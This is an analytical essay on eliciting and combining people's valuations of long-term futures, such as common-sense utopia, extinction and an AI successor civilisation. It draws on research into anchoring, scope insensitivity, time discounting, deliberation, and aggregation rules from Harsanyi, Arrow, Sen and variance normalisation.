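Pollsters have reasons to avoid detailed questions about distant futures. One told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast, that surveys of the public have to stick to broad attitudes. Even then, around a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some questions about AI.

Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of the public to place a civilisation of AI successors on a scale between extinction and common-sense utopia, or to judge how much its value depends on whether the AIs are conscious, whether they share human values, or whether people agreed to hand over to them. There are no such figures for altered humans either, or for how far below extinction a lasting dystopia would be. The Sentience Institute's 2025 summary mentions work on what people expect from futures with sentient AI, but those expectations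 don't show how much people would value such futures.

Parfit's question could be adapted for this purpose without asking anyone for a number. In the first outcome, humanity survives and builds common-sense utopia. In the second, everyone dies painlessly and peaceful, conscious AIs flourish in their place. In the third, everyone dies painlessly and nothing replaces them. Respondents who rank the outcomes in that order would then say whether the gap in value is greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Anyone who chooses the gap between the second and third puts the AI civilisation above 50.

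## Anchoring, framing and insensitivity to size

Someone who has never compared a civilisation of AIs with a utopia has to work out an answer during the interview. She will probably use whatever information is available, such as a number in the previous question or the one detail of the description that she can picture. Psychologists and economists have studied these influences mostly with prices, risks and public goods, and seldom with futures, but their experiments still show what kinds of error to expect and how large the errors can be.

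### An arbitrary first number

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have seen earlier. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. They spun the wheel, asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. People gave higher estimates when the wheel stopped on a higher number, even though the number appeared to be random.

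That question has a correct answer, which most people don't know. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found the same effect when people only had to consult their own tastes. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine and computer accessories, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay, knowing that a random draw might hold them to it. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

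Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They knew which product they preferred, but not how much either was worth to them. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. A person's answers make sense relative to one another, but their overall level is arbitrary.

The students might have been unsure how good the products were, so to rule this out the researchers had 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listen to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. They asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the sound, three times each. The first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60 cents. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, and the amounts they asked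 for rose with duration in the same proportions. The two groups' answers did not converge over the nine rounds.

Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a wide range of acceptable prices, settle on a point in that range with their first answer, and then try to keep later answers consistent with it. In a further experiment that supports this account, they played three different but similarly unpleasant sounds and suggested a price with each, in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents for one group and the reverse for the other. By the third sound, both groups had seen the same three prices. Those who began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and those who began with 90 asked for 63, so the first price influenced them more than the latest one.

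Anchoring could distort a survey of futures in the same way. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100, one questionnaire might open by asking whether the AI civilisation is worth more or less than 10, while another uses 60. A respondent to the first might then give the AI civilisation 15 and common-sense utopia 30, while a respondent to the second gives them 40 and 80. Both respondents make the utopia twice as good as the AI civilisation, but if survival leads to each of these futures with equal probability, F is 22.5% on the first set of answers and 60% on the second. With an 80% chance of survival, raising F to 100% would then gain about 14 times as much as guaranteeing survival on the first set of answers, and less than 3 times as much on the second.

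Internal consistency therefore doesn't show that the level of someone's answers is meaningful. Moss found that most of Sempere's researchers made only moderate errors, which shows that their ratios fitted together fairly well, but they could also have done so around a different starting point. A shift in level is harmless on a scale with no fixed unit, where it doesn't matter whether a listener calls a tone 10 or 1,000. On a scale with two fixed endpoints, each number has a definite meaning, so a respondent whose answers all shift upwards has made a different claim about the world.

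The opening question may even determine whether people consider something good or bad. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. Students first asked about paying to hear Ariely read poetry later offered money for a reading, while those first asked about being paid to listen later demanded money. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings. A questionnaire that opens by asking how many centuries of utopia would make up for a century of the AI civilisation already suggests that the AI civilisation is worse than extinction.

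Researchers dispute how strong these effects are. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment for *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014) and found a much weaker effect. The first number may also influence only some kinds of judgment. In one of the original experiments, it changed the payment people demanded but not where they ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Rankings of futures may be similarly unaffected.

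Anchoring also affects choices that don't involve money. Ariely and colleagues asked people at Berkeley to choose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the unpleasant sound. To avoid the drink, people who had first considered one minute of the sound would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. Questions that trade centuries of one future against centuries of another have the same structure.

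### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of format on answers about human extinction comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which also produced the medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The institute also questioned 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

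The researchers then went back to the same sample with a different question. They showed respondents ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median with reference odds | Ratio |
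|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring and suggests that both formats distort answers. People connect "1 in X" with lotteries and lightning, so they think of tiny chances. In everyday life they use percentages mostly for chances between 1% and 100%, so a percentage box raises their answers. At least one set of answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The researchers introduced the examples and the odds format at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the drop. Giving some people the examples with a percentage box, and others the odds format with no examples, would separate the two effects.

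Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). The researchers removed the least likely events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest odds that remained. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to communicate that the risk is very low. He also recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Some people apparently use numbers like adjectives, choosing one that sounds suitably small in the format they are given.

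These answers are probabilities, but a standard gamble uses probabilities to measure values. One question is what chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who thinks "a very small chance would do" might write 2% in a percentage box, which makes the best feasible future 50 times as good as the utopia. If she were shown the chances of being struck by lightning or winning a lottery for comparison, she might write 1 in 30 million, which makes it 30 million times as good.

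Small chances distort answers even when the format stays the same. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's staff write that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked about them. Asking respondents how much a small chance of dystopia matters to them may therefore make it matter more to them.

Ratings that don't involve chance may be at least as exposed to anchoring as probability estimates, because reference points for probabilities can be facts. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million, then changed her answer to 1 in 70,000 after he told her the odds for lightning. He gave the correct figure as about 1 in 50,000. Because the answers to such questions are known, researchers can use them to test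 which formats produce accurate estimates. Nobody can look up the value of a civilisation of AIs, so the numbers in a list of reference futures would only be the researchers' opinions.

Answers about values may be less sensitive to the format of a question than forecasts are, because a respondent can have a firm moral view, for instance that AIs are worth nothing, and no format is likely to move her far from it. Experts with settled forecasts may be harder to influence for the same reason, but when Karger spoke in 2024 the institute had not tried the reference odds on experts or superforecasters.

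### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Insensitivity to size means giving nearly the same value to things that differ greatly in number or extent. The standard example came out of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Exxon expected officials to measure the damage by contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that isn't sold in any market. It hired a research group to examine the method.

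For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues interviewed shoppers in malls about migratory waterfowl that die in oil holding ponds. They asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Daniel Kahneman and others have since suggested that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how that image makes them feel, so the number of birds has little effect on the amount.

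Exxon had an obvious interest in an unflattering result, although Kevin Boyle, a member of the group, writes in a later foreword that the company did not influence the choice of topics or the conduct of the studies. Critics pointed out more specifically that the questionnaire also described the birds as shares of the whole population, from much less than 1% to about 2%, so someone who cared about the survival of the species could reasonably treat all three numbers as negligible.

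Other studies gave mixed results. In one, people would pay about as much to clean one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean all the province's polluted lakes. The economist Richard Carson replied to the critics in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* with more than 30 tests that used independent samples, and most of them detected some sensitivity to size. But a test can detect some sensitivity even when the amount people would pay rises by far too little. The argument went on for decades, and the OECD notes that the economist Jerry Hausman was still calling the method "hopeless" in 2012.

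People respond much more to size when they see several sizes. An experiment by Ariely and colleagues with 90 students shows how this relates to anchoring. The students said how much they would have to be paid to hear 100, 300 and 600 seconds of an unpleasant sound. Some began with the shortest duration and others with the longest.

| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
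| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

A researcher who looked only at each student's first answer would compare $3.78 with $5.16 and conclude that a sound six times as long is 1.4 times as bad. Within each row, the price for the longest sound is about twice the price for the shortest, or slightly more. The students had little idea what to charge for any particular sound, but once they had named a price, they knew to charge more for a longer sound and less for a shorter one.

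Showing every respondent the full range therefore helps but doesn't solve the problem. Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff found the same pattern with household goods such as toilet paper and tuna, where quantity affected price 2.5 times as much when each person valued both a small and a large quantity. They suspected that people respond to where a quantity falls within the range they see, and hardly at all to which range the researcher chose. If so, civilisations of one, ten and a hundred billion people might get the same three ratings as civilisations of one billion, one quadrillion and one sextillion.

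Futures can differ a billionfold in population, a far wider range than the experiments on birds and noises covered. The table shows how many times as good a respondent would rate a happy civilisation with a billion times as many people, assuming that value rises as a fixed power of size. The power is calculated from each experiment's smallest and largest quantities.

| Source of the rule | Increase in size | Increase in answers | Implied rating for a billionfold increase |
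|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, separate groups | 100-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.5 times as good |
| Sounds of 10 to 60 seconds, same people | 6-fold | 2.3-fold | about 18,000 times as good |
| Value proportional to numbers | any | equal | 1 billion times as good |

No experiment has covered such a range, so the middle column of a real survey could look quite different. The calculation illustrates how the choice between showing one size and showing several can change the result by a factor of more than 10,000 without any change in what people believe.

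Some moral views justify a flat response. Someone who values the existence of a flourishing civilisation, with its art and knowledge, may see little gain in copying it across a billion planets. So may someone who considers only average happiness, or who thinks total value has a low upper limit. Multiplying these respondents' answers by population, to correct a supposed mistake, would replace their views with total utilitarianism.

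To tell whether a respondent thinks size is unimportant or has overlooked it, a researcher has to show her both sizes and ask for her reason. If she sees that one civilisation has a billion times as many people as the other and still rates them equally, she probably does so deliberately. The researcher should also ask her about miserable civilisations, because many people who are content with a small happy civilisation would object strongly to multiplying a miserable one, as Caviola and colleagues' participants did. Someone who gives the same rating to a thousand and a trillion tortured people may consistently hold an unusual view, but it is more likely that she hasn't taken in the numbers. However, people who see the sizes together may infer that the researcher expects the difference to matter.

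### Lives saved a century from now

Distance in time is another kind of size, and the wording of a question about it can reverse the result. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney surveyed 3,000 American households about programmes that would save lives now or later. The median respondent considered saving one person today as good as saving 6 people in 25 years or 45 in 100 years.

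These answers amount to a discount rate of 7.4% a year over 25 years and 3.9% over a century. At the first rate, people would want 1,296 lives a century from now for each life today, instead of 45, so they don't seem to be applying any single rate. If the lower rate continued for a thousand years, one life today would outweigh about 34 quadrillion lives a thousand years from now. Almost nothing that happened in the long-run future would then affect the value of a whole future.

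Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, doubted that people care so little about later generations. Respondents choosing between programmes may also expect medical advances to save the people of the next century anyway, or doubt that a programme would still be running by then. He asked for the comparison in several other ways and got very different answers. When he asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one a hundred years from now, most judged them equally bad.

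The weight on a life in a hundred years is therefore about 1/45 by one method and 1 by another. Frederick's comparison is better suited to a survey of whole futures, because respondents judge only how bad an event is and not what anyone should fund. But "equally bad" is the respectable answer, and people may give it without considering what it would commit them to. A respondent who gives future lives equal weight should be willing to sacrifice many people today for a slightly larger number in the distant future, and many respondents would refuse. They might refuse because they doubt the programme, feel special duties to the living, or care less about the unborn, and only the last of these reasons belongs in a valuation.

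### Training people to be consistent

If different methods give different values, researchers can try to make respondents reconcile them. In *Analog Scale, Magnitude Estimation, and Person Trade-off as Measures of Health Utility*, Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2001) compared these three ways of measuring how bad health conditions are. An analog scale is a rating line. In a person trade-off, respondents say how many people cured of a lesser condition would be as good as one person cured of a worse one.

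Answers to the three kinds of question should agree. If the worst condition is at 100 on the line and another is a fifth as bad, the second belongs at 20, the multiple between them is 5, and curing five people of the second is as good as curing one person of the worst. People's answers conflicted, but Baron and colleagues found that training in consistency improved the agreement.

The same training could work for futures. A respondent might say that the AI civilisation is half as far above extinction as common-sense utopia, and that common-sense utopia is a tenth as far above it as a galaxy of such utopias. On a line with extinction at 0 and the galaxy at 100, the AI civilisation should then be at 5. If she has marked it at 30, the interviewer can show her the conflict and ask which of her answers she wants to change. A person trade-off would ask how many planets of AIs would be as good as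 one planet of happy humans. That question suits respondents who think value adds up across planets, but it would mislead anyone who doesn't.

Agreement between methods is better evidence than consistency within one, because each method has different faults. A line compresses large differences and a multiple does not, so if people give the same value with both, compression is less likely to explain it. But trained respondents may have reached agreement by carrying their first answer over to the other methods, which would again be coherent arbitrariness. A researcher could check this by starting some people with the line and others with the trade-off. If both groups reach the same value after training, the starting point can't have produced it.

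Interviewers should vary their starting numbers. In his foreword to Desvousges and colleagues, Boyle recalls that economists used to raise or lower a suggested price until the respondent changed her answer, and that the method lost its reputation because the final price depended on the first one. A standard gamble that always begins with a 50% chance of the best feasible future closely resembles that procedure. Some interviewers could begin at 5% and others at 95%, and the difference between their results would measure how much the starting number affects the answers.

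Asking for a range can also help, if it comes before the single estimate. Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an analyst who asks an expert how strong a dangerous radio signal would have to be, is told 4,000 terawatts, and then asks for a 98% confidence interval. He writes that this looks perfectly reasonable but contains at least two major mistakes, and that a well-known 1975 study of reactor safety used the same approach. Anchoring is a likely problem, since an expert who has just named 4,000 will tend to choose limits close to it. A respondent could instead begin with the lowest and highest values she finds defensible for the AI civilisation.

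### Thinking longer and talking it over

Repetition alone seems to do little, as the nine rounds of noise showed. Reflection can change answers a good deal, but the direction may depend on who prompts it. In a study by Schubert and colleagues, reminding people of long-term consequences roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, and different reminders might have had other effects. Karger says that even for forecasts of unlikely events, researchers don't know whether careful thought beats a quick guess. A fairer test would offer considerations from several moral views, let respondents choose which to read, and record their answers before and after.

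Discussion adds a further danger, because a group can converge on an arbitrary number and its agreement can be mistaken for evidence that the number is right. Ariely and colleagues ran one of their noise experiments as an auction, in groups of six to eight people who could see each other's bids on a board. The researchers first mentioned 10 cents to some groups and $1 to others. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, but each group settled around its own arbitrary level. The average payment per sound was 8 cents in the groups that began with 10 cents and 59 cents in those that began with $1.

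Anchoring can also happen across a community over years. titotal describes how a prominent thinker might put a risk at 5%, after which others stay near that number until it becomes the moderate position. If the first guess had been 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position. People who read the same few authors on the value of the future could give similar survey answers for the same reason.

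People with strong opinions hardly seem to converge. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters had an incentive to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, yet neither group persuaded the other much. On one question the gap between the groups fell from about 5.5 percentage points to 2.5, while one group's estimate remained about ten times the other's. Whether that is progress depends on whether one measures the difference or the ratio, and choosing between them would be just as awkward if two groups disagreed about the value of a future.

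In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more structured debate between 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but converged very little.

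The debate showed that the two groups disagreed mostly about timing. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and included disasters short of extinction, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Discussion could also reveal different assumptions behind people's value ratings. One person might rate the AI civilisation at 2 because she assumes the AIs feel nothing, while another rates it at 70 because he assumes they are happy. If the description specified what the AIs feel, any remaining gap would more likely reflect a moral disagreement.

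Testing whether deliberation corrects valuations or only makes them uniform requires more than one group. Respondents would first write down their values in private, so that no early speaker sets the level. They would then talk in separate groups, each of which had seen a different opening number. If the groups reach similar values for the AI civilisation, something other than the opening number produced that agreement. If each group instead settles near its own opening number, the agreement within groups is no better evidence that the values are correct than the agreement in the auctions.

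## Combining the answers of different people

Respondents may still disagree after any amount of discussion, so a researcher who wants a single answer needs a rule for combining their numbers, and the choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla value three futures on a scale where extinction is 0, common-sense utopia is 100, and answers above 100 are allowed. Ana and Ben much prefer the utopia to a civilisation of AI successors. Carla thinks the AI civilisation would be a hundred times as good as the utopia, because it would fill a great many galaxies with happy minds.

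| Respondent | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | AI civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Ben | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Carla | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |

The raw totals are 300 for the utopia and 10,030 for the AI civilisation. The AI civilisation's total is higher only because of Carla's answers, without which the totals would be 200 and 30.

Normalisation, which means rescaling each person's numbers by a common rule before combining them, reduces Carla's influence. One rule divides each person's numbers by their range, so that everyone's worst future scores 0 and everyone's best scores 1. The utopia then gets 1 from Ana, 1 from Ben and 0.01 from Carla, and it beats the AI civilisation by 2.01 to 1.30. Another rule divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation, which is about 45 for Ana, 43 for Ben and 4,691 for Carla, so that everyone's numbers have the same variance,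 a measure of spread. With extinction kept at 0, the utopia wins by about 4.56 to 2.82. A researcher could also use the median, or middle answer, for each future instead of a sum, which gives 100 for the utopia and 20 for the AI civilisation.

| Rule | Utopia | AI civilisation | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the raw numbers | 300 | 10,030 | The gap between extinction and utopia counts equally for everyone |
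| Equalise the range, then add | 2.01 | 1.30 | The gap between a person's worst and best futures counts equally for everyone |
| Equalise the variance, then add | 4.56 | 2.82 | The typical spread of a person's values counts equally for everyone |
| Take the median | 100 | 20 | Everyone means the same by each number, and only the middle answer counts |

The researcher has already normalised the raw numbers by giving everybody the same two endpoints, so adding them is not a neutral option. If the questionnaire had put each person's favourite future at 100 instead, Carla would have written 1 for the utopia, and the raw totals would have been 201 and 130.

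### Comparing strength of preference

All the rules that add numbers require a judgement about how one person's units compare with another's. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no such judgement has a scientific basis, because "no common denominator of feelings is possible". *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) describes how economists accepted this and for decades tried to judge social changes without comparing one person's gains with another's losses. That left them with little more than the Pareto criterion, under which a change is an improvement if it makes everyone better off. This criterion can't rank the outcomes in our example, because Carla would lose if the utopia won and the others would lose if it didn't.

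The economist Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that people make such comparisons all the time. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will try to work out which friend would enjoy it most. They are comparing how much difference the ticket would make to each friend, and adding people's values requires only comparisons of this kind. If Ben raised all his numbers by 50, both futures' totals would rise by 50, and the same future would still have the higher total.

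Harsanyi admits that some comparisons may be impossible. He gives the example of people who claim to greatly enjoy a very esoteric form of abstract art that does not move him. He sees no way to tell whether they enjoy it or deceive themselves. He thinks few moral or political decisions depend on such cases, but judgements about AI civilisations may, since Ana may find Carla's enthusiasm as baffling as he found the art.

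Sen's answer to Robbins is that rough comparisons are often enough. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without being able to put an exact number on anyone's feelings. The same approach works here. Let one of Carla's points count for w when one of Ana's or Ben's counts for 1. The utopia leads by 90 points with Ana and 80 with Ben, and trails by 9,900 with Carla, so it wins if

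9,900·w < 170,

or w is below about 1/58. Anyone who is sure that the right figure lies somewhere between 1/1,000 and 1/100 can therefore choose the utopia without settling on a number.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding up people's values in 1955. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets it out, the theorem has three premises. Each person's ranking of gambles meets the conditions of expected utility theory, the ones behind the standard gamble. The overall ranking meets them too. And if one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, and better for somebody, then it is better overall. It follows that the overall value of a future x is a weighted sum,

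V(x) = w₁·v₁(x) + w₂·v₂(x) + … + wₙ·vₙ(x),

with every weight above 0.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that the theorem does not determine the weights. Each person's values come from that person's gambles alone, and multiplying all of one person's values by ten describes the same preferences equally well. Adding the raw numbers gives Ana, Ben and Carla equal weights. Equalising the range or the variance gives Carla roughly a hundredth of the weight of the others, which is below 1/58, so the utopia wins. All three rules are compatible with the theorem, even though they do not all produce the same winner.

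Harsanyi thought the result should be a plain average. According to *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he saw no need for a further assumption that everyone counts equally. In another argument, he imagined an observer with an equal chance of becoming any member of society. But that observer has to decide whether a gain for Ana is larger than a loss for Carla, so this argument faces the same problem of comparison.

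Greaves also describes doubts about the premises. Some critics hold that people have the final say on their tastes but not on matters of fact, so a gamble that everyone favours because of mistaken beliefs might not be better. A survey can avoid part of this problem by asking for values and leaving the probabilities to others. It can't avoid a second problem, which is that Harsanyi's numbers measure how good a future is for each person, whereas Carla is judging how good a future is for the universe. She expects no personal benefit from distant galaxies full of AIs. Giving everyone's interests equal weight is therefore different from giving everyone's moral opinions equal weight, and the theorem supports the second only for someone who accepts its premises for opinions too.

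The median can't be written as a weighted sum, so it has to break one of the premises. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla value futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and utopia is 100. Ana values future X at 100, Ben values future Y at 100, and all their other values for X and Y are 0. Both futures then have a median of 0, the same as extinction. Yet a coin toss between them is worth 50 to Ana, 50 to Ben and 0 to Carla, so its median is 50, half as good as utopia. Taking the median for each future first and then averaging gives the coin toss a 0. But this ranks it below a future that Ana and Ben value at 40 and Carla at 0, although Ana and Ben prefer the coin toss and Carla is indifferent.

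### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't forbid

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that seems to rule out any satisfactory way of combining people's views. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of at least three options into one overall ranking, and asked for four things:

- The rule works for every possible set of rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
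- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is the independence condition.

No rule satisfies all four conditions. Majority voting on pairs of options fails, for example, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Ana and Ben rank the utopia above the AI civilisation and the AI civilisation above extinction, while Carla ranks the AI civilisation first. Her ranking would be the same if she had valued the AI civilisation at 101 instead of 10,000, but its raw total would fall from 10,030 to 131. Arrow deliberately excluded the sizes of people's values because he shared the view that comparing one person's utility with another's has no meaning.

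Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if people report how strong their preferences are but nobody can compare those strengths between people. It no longer holds once such comparisons are possible. Even knowing who would be worse off than whom is enough, since a rule could then favour whoever is worst off. If Ana's, Ben's and Carla's points are comparable, adding them up meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for numbers. The comparison between the utopia and the AI civilisation then depends only on the numbers people gave to those two futures.

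Normalised totals don't satisfy the independence condition. In an example from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), one person values three options at 1, 0 and 0, and another values them at 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option wins by 4/3 to 1. If the first person instead valued the second option at 1/2, the second option would win by 3/2 to 4/3, although neither person has changed which of the two they prefer. The scores depend on each person's best and worst options as well as on which of the two they prefer. A researcher who rescales answers because true comparisons between people seem impossible therefore has to give up the independence condition.

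The problem can also be avoided if people's rankings are similar enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* illustrates this with three bears choosing the temperature of their shared porridge. Each bear has a favourite temperature and likes the porridge less the further it is from that temperature. With an odd number of such voters, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. People's rankings of futures might fit this pattern if everybody judged futures only by how much control humans keep. Carla and Ana probably don't judge by the same single feature, though some evidence suggests that discussion brings people's rankings closer to the pattern.

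### The case for equal variance

If the true comparisons are unknown, a researcher can ask which normalisation is fairest. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that a good rule gives everyone "equal say", and they argue that equalising the variance does this best. They mostly discuss a related problem, in which one person is unsure which moral theory is right and the theories take the place of people, but they expect their arguments to apply to both problems.

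Some rules for combining people's answers go wrong. One, which the economist Amartya Sen once mentioned, rescales each person's values so that the distance from their worst option to their average is the same for everyone. Suppose one respondent values nine futures at 100 and one at 0, and another values nine at 0 and one at 100. They should have the same influence, because their views are mirror images. But the distances before rescaling are 90 and 10, so the rule would give the second respondent nine times as much influence as the first.

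Equalising the range treats these two alike but fails in other cases. For example, one respondent rating ten futures might give 100 to the five with humans in them and 0 to the rest, while another gives 100 to one future, 0 to another and 50 to the remaining eight. Both ranges are 100, but the first respondent has a strong opinion about many more pairs of futures. Their standard deviations are 50 and about 22, so equalising the variance more than doubles the second respondent's influence relative to the first.

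Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give a more extreme example of the same failure. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. If the two theories are scaled to the same range, a lie is as bad on the second as ten billion lives of agony on the first. She therefore must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her confidence in the second theory falls to one in a hundred million.

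Their main argument is geometric. With three futures, a person's values are the coordinates of a point in space. Someone who gives every future the same value has no influence on the choice, and all such indifferent people lie on one straight line. The authors measure a person's say by the distance from that line, which is

√[(v₁ − m)² + (v₂ − m)² + (v₃ − m)²],

where m is the average of the person's three values. For a given number of futures, this is proportional to the standard deviation. Ana's distance is about 78 and Carla's about 8,124. Moving everyone to the same distance means giving everyone the same variance.

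The result depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the largest single difference rather than the ordinary straight-line distance, the same argument supports equal ranges. The authors concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure, so they add a second argument based on voting power. Suppose we know nothing about other people's views and give one person slightly more weight. If equal say means that the extra weight has the same chance of changing the decision whoever gets it, the right rule equalises the average difference between pairs of options. If it means that the extra weight brings the same expected improvement, by that person's own measure, the right rule equalises the variance. The authors prefer the second reading because changing a decision matters more when more is at stake.

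Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation, like other rules that avoid real comparisons between theories, can recommend a series of choices that every theory considers worse than the opposite choices. Similarly, a group that applied the rule to its members' answers could follow it through several decisions and end up with a result that all of them regret.

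Whether equal say is the right aim is also debatable. It gives someone who barely cares which future comes about as much influence as someone who cares about nothing else. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider the argument that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so a theory on which more is at stake should count for more. Fairness is more relevant to Ana, Ben and Carla, because they are people. But if the survey is meant to find out how good the futures are, and Carla is right, being fair to Ana and Ben leads to an enormous mistake.

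### Adding a future nobody wants

Because normalised scores depend on the whole list of futures, adding a future that nobody would choose can change which one wins. Arrow noticed in 1951 that equalising the range has this effect (*Quantifying Inefficiency*, 2024). Suppose the researcher adds a lasting dystopia that Ana, Ben and Carla all value at −100. Ana's and Ben's ranges double to 200, which halves their influence, while Carla's range grows only from 10,000 to 10,100. The table gives the new scores, measured from extinction.

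| Futures on the list | Equal ranges: utopia to AI civilisation | Equal variances: utopia to AI civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| The original three | 2.01 to 1.30 | 4.56 to 2.82 |
| With one dystopia | 1.01 to 1.14 | 2.84 to 2.73 |
| With two equally bad dystopias | 1.01 to 1.14 | 2.66 to 2.89 |

If the researcher equalises the ranges, adding one dystopia to the list is enough to put the AI civilisation ahead of the utopia. If the researcher equalises the variances, two dystopias are needed. The list might contain two only because somebody listed a dystopia run by humans and one run by AIs separately.

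Using a new scale for each decision makes matters worse, because the group's preferences can become circular. In one example, ten respondents value three futures, P, Q and R. Four value them at 0, 1 and 2, three at 2, 0 and 1, and three at 1, 2 and 0. When only two futures are compared, every normalisation gives each person's favourite the same lead, so the majority's favourite wins. Q then beats P by seven to three, R beats Q by seven to three, and P beats R by six to four. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use these figures, with degrees of confidence in place of numbers of people, to argue for one scale based on all the choices that might arise. They acknowledge that such a scale is much harder to apply, since it requires knowing roughly where each option falls among all possible options. A survey could come closer to their proposal by fixing a long and varied list of futures before anyone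 answers, and using that list to scale every comparison.

### Answering to win

So far the respondents have answered honestly. They have little reason not to in an anonymous academic survey, but they have a reason to exaggerate if they believe the combined answer will influence a decision. When the researcher adds raw numbers, anyone can get the result they want by writing a large enough number, positive or negative. If Ana wrote −20,000 for the AI civilisation, the utopia would win. Carla could then answer with a million, and the rule sets no limit on either of them.

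Normalisation prevents this kind of bidding. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives this as one reason for rescaling, since nobody can then outweigh others by reporting extremely high values. But respondents can still gain by pushing futures to the ends of the scale. With one dystopia on the list and equal ranges, the AI civilisation beats the utopia by 1.14 to 1.01. Ana thinks the AI civilisation is a little better than extinction. If she claims that it is as bad as the dystopia, her range stays the same, but the AI civilisation's score drops to 0.59 and the utopia wins. People with moderate opinions of a rival future have the most to gain from such a lie, because their honest answers are far from the end of the scale. If they answer honestly while others exaggerate, they lose influence.

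Scaling everyone's answers to equal variance rewards a different lie. With one dystopia on the list, Carla loses by 2.73 to 2.84 if she answers honestly. If she claims that the utopia is as far below extinction as the AI civilisation is above it, she puts nearly all her influence into the comparison between the utopia and the AI civilisation, and wins by 1.84 to 1.40.

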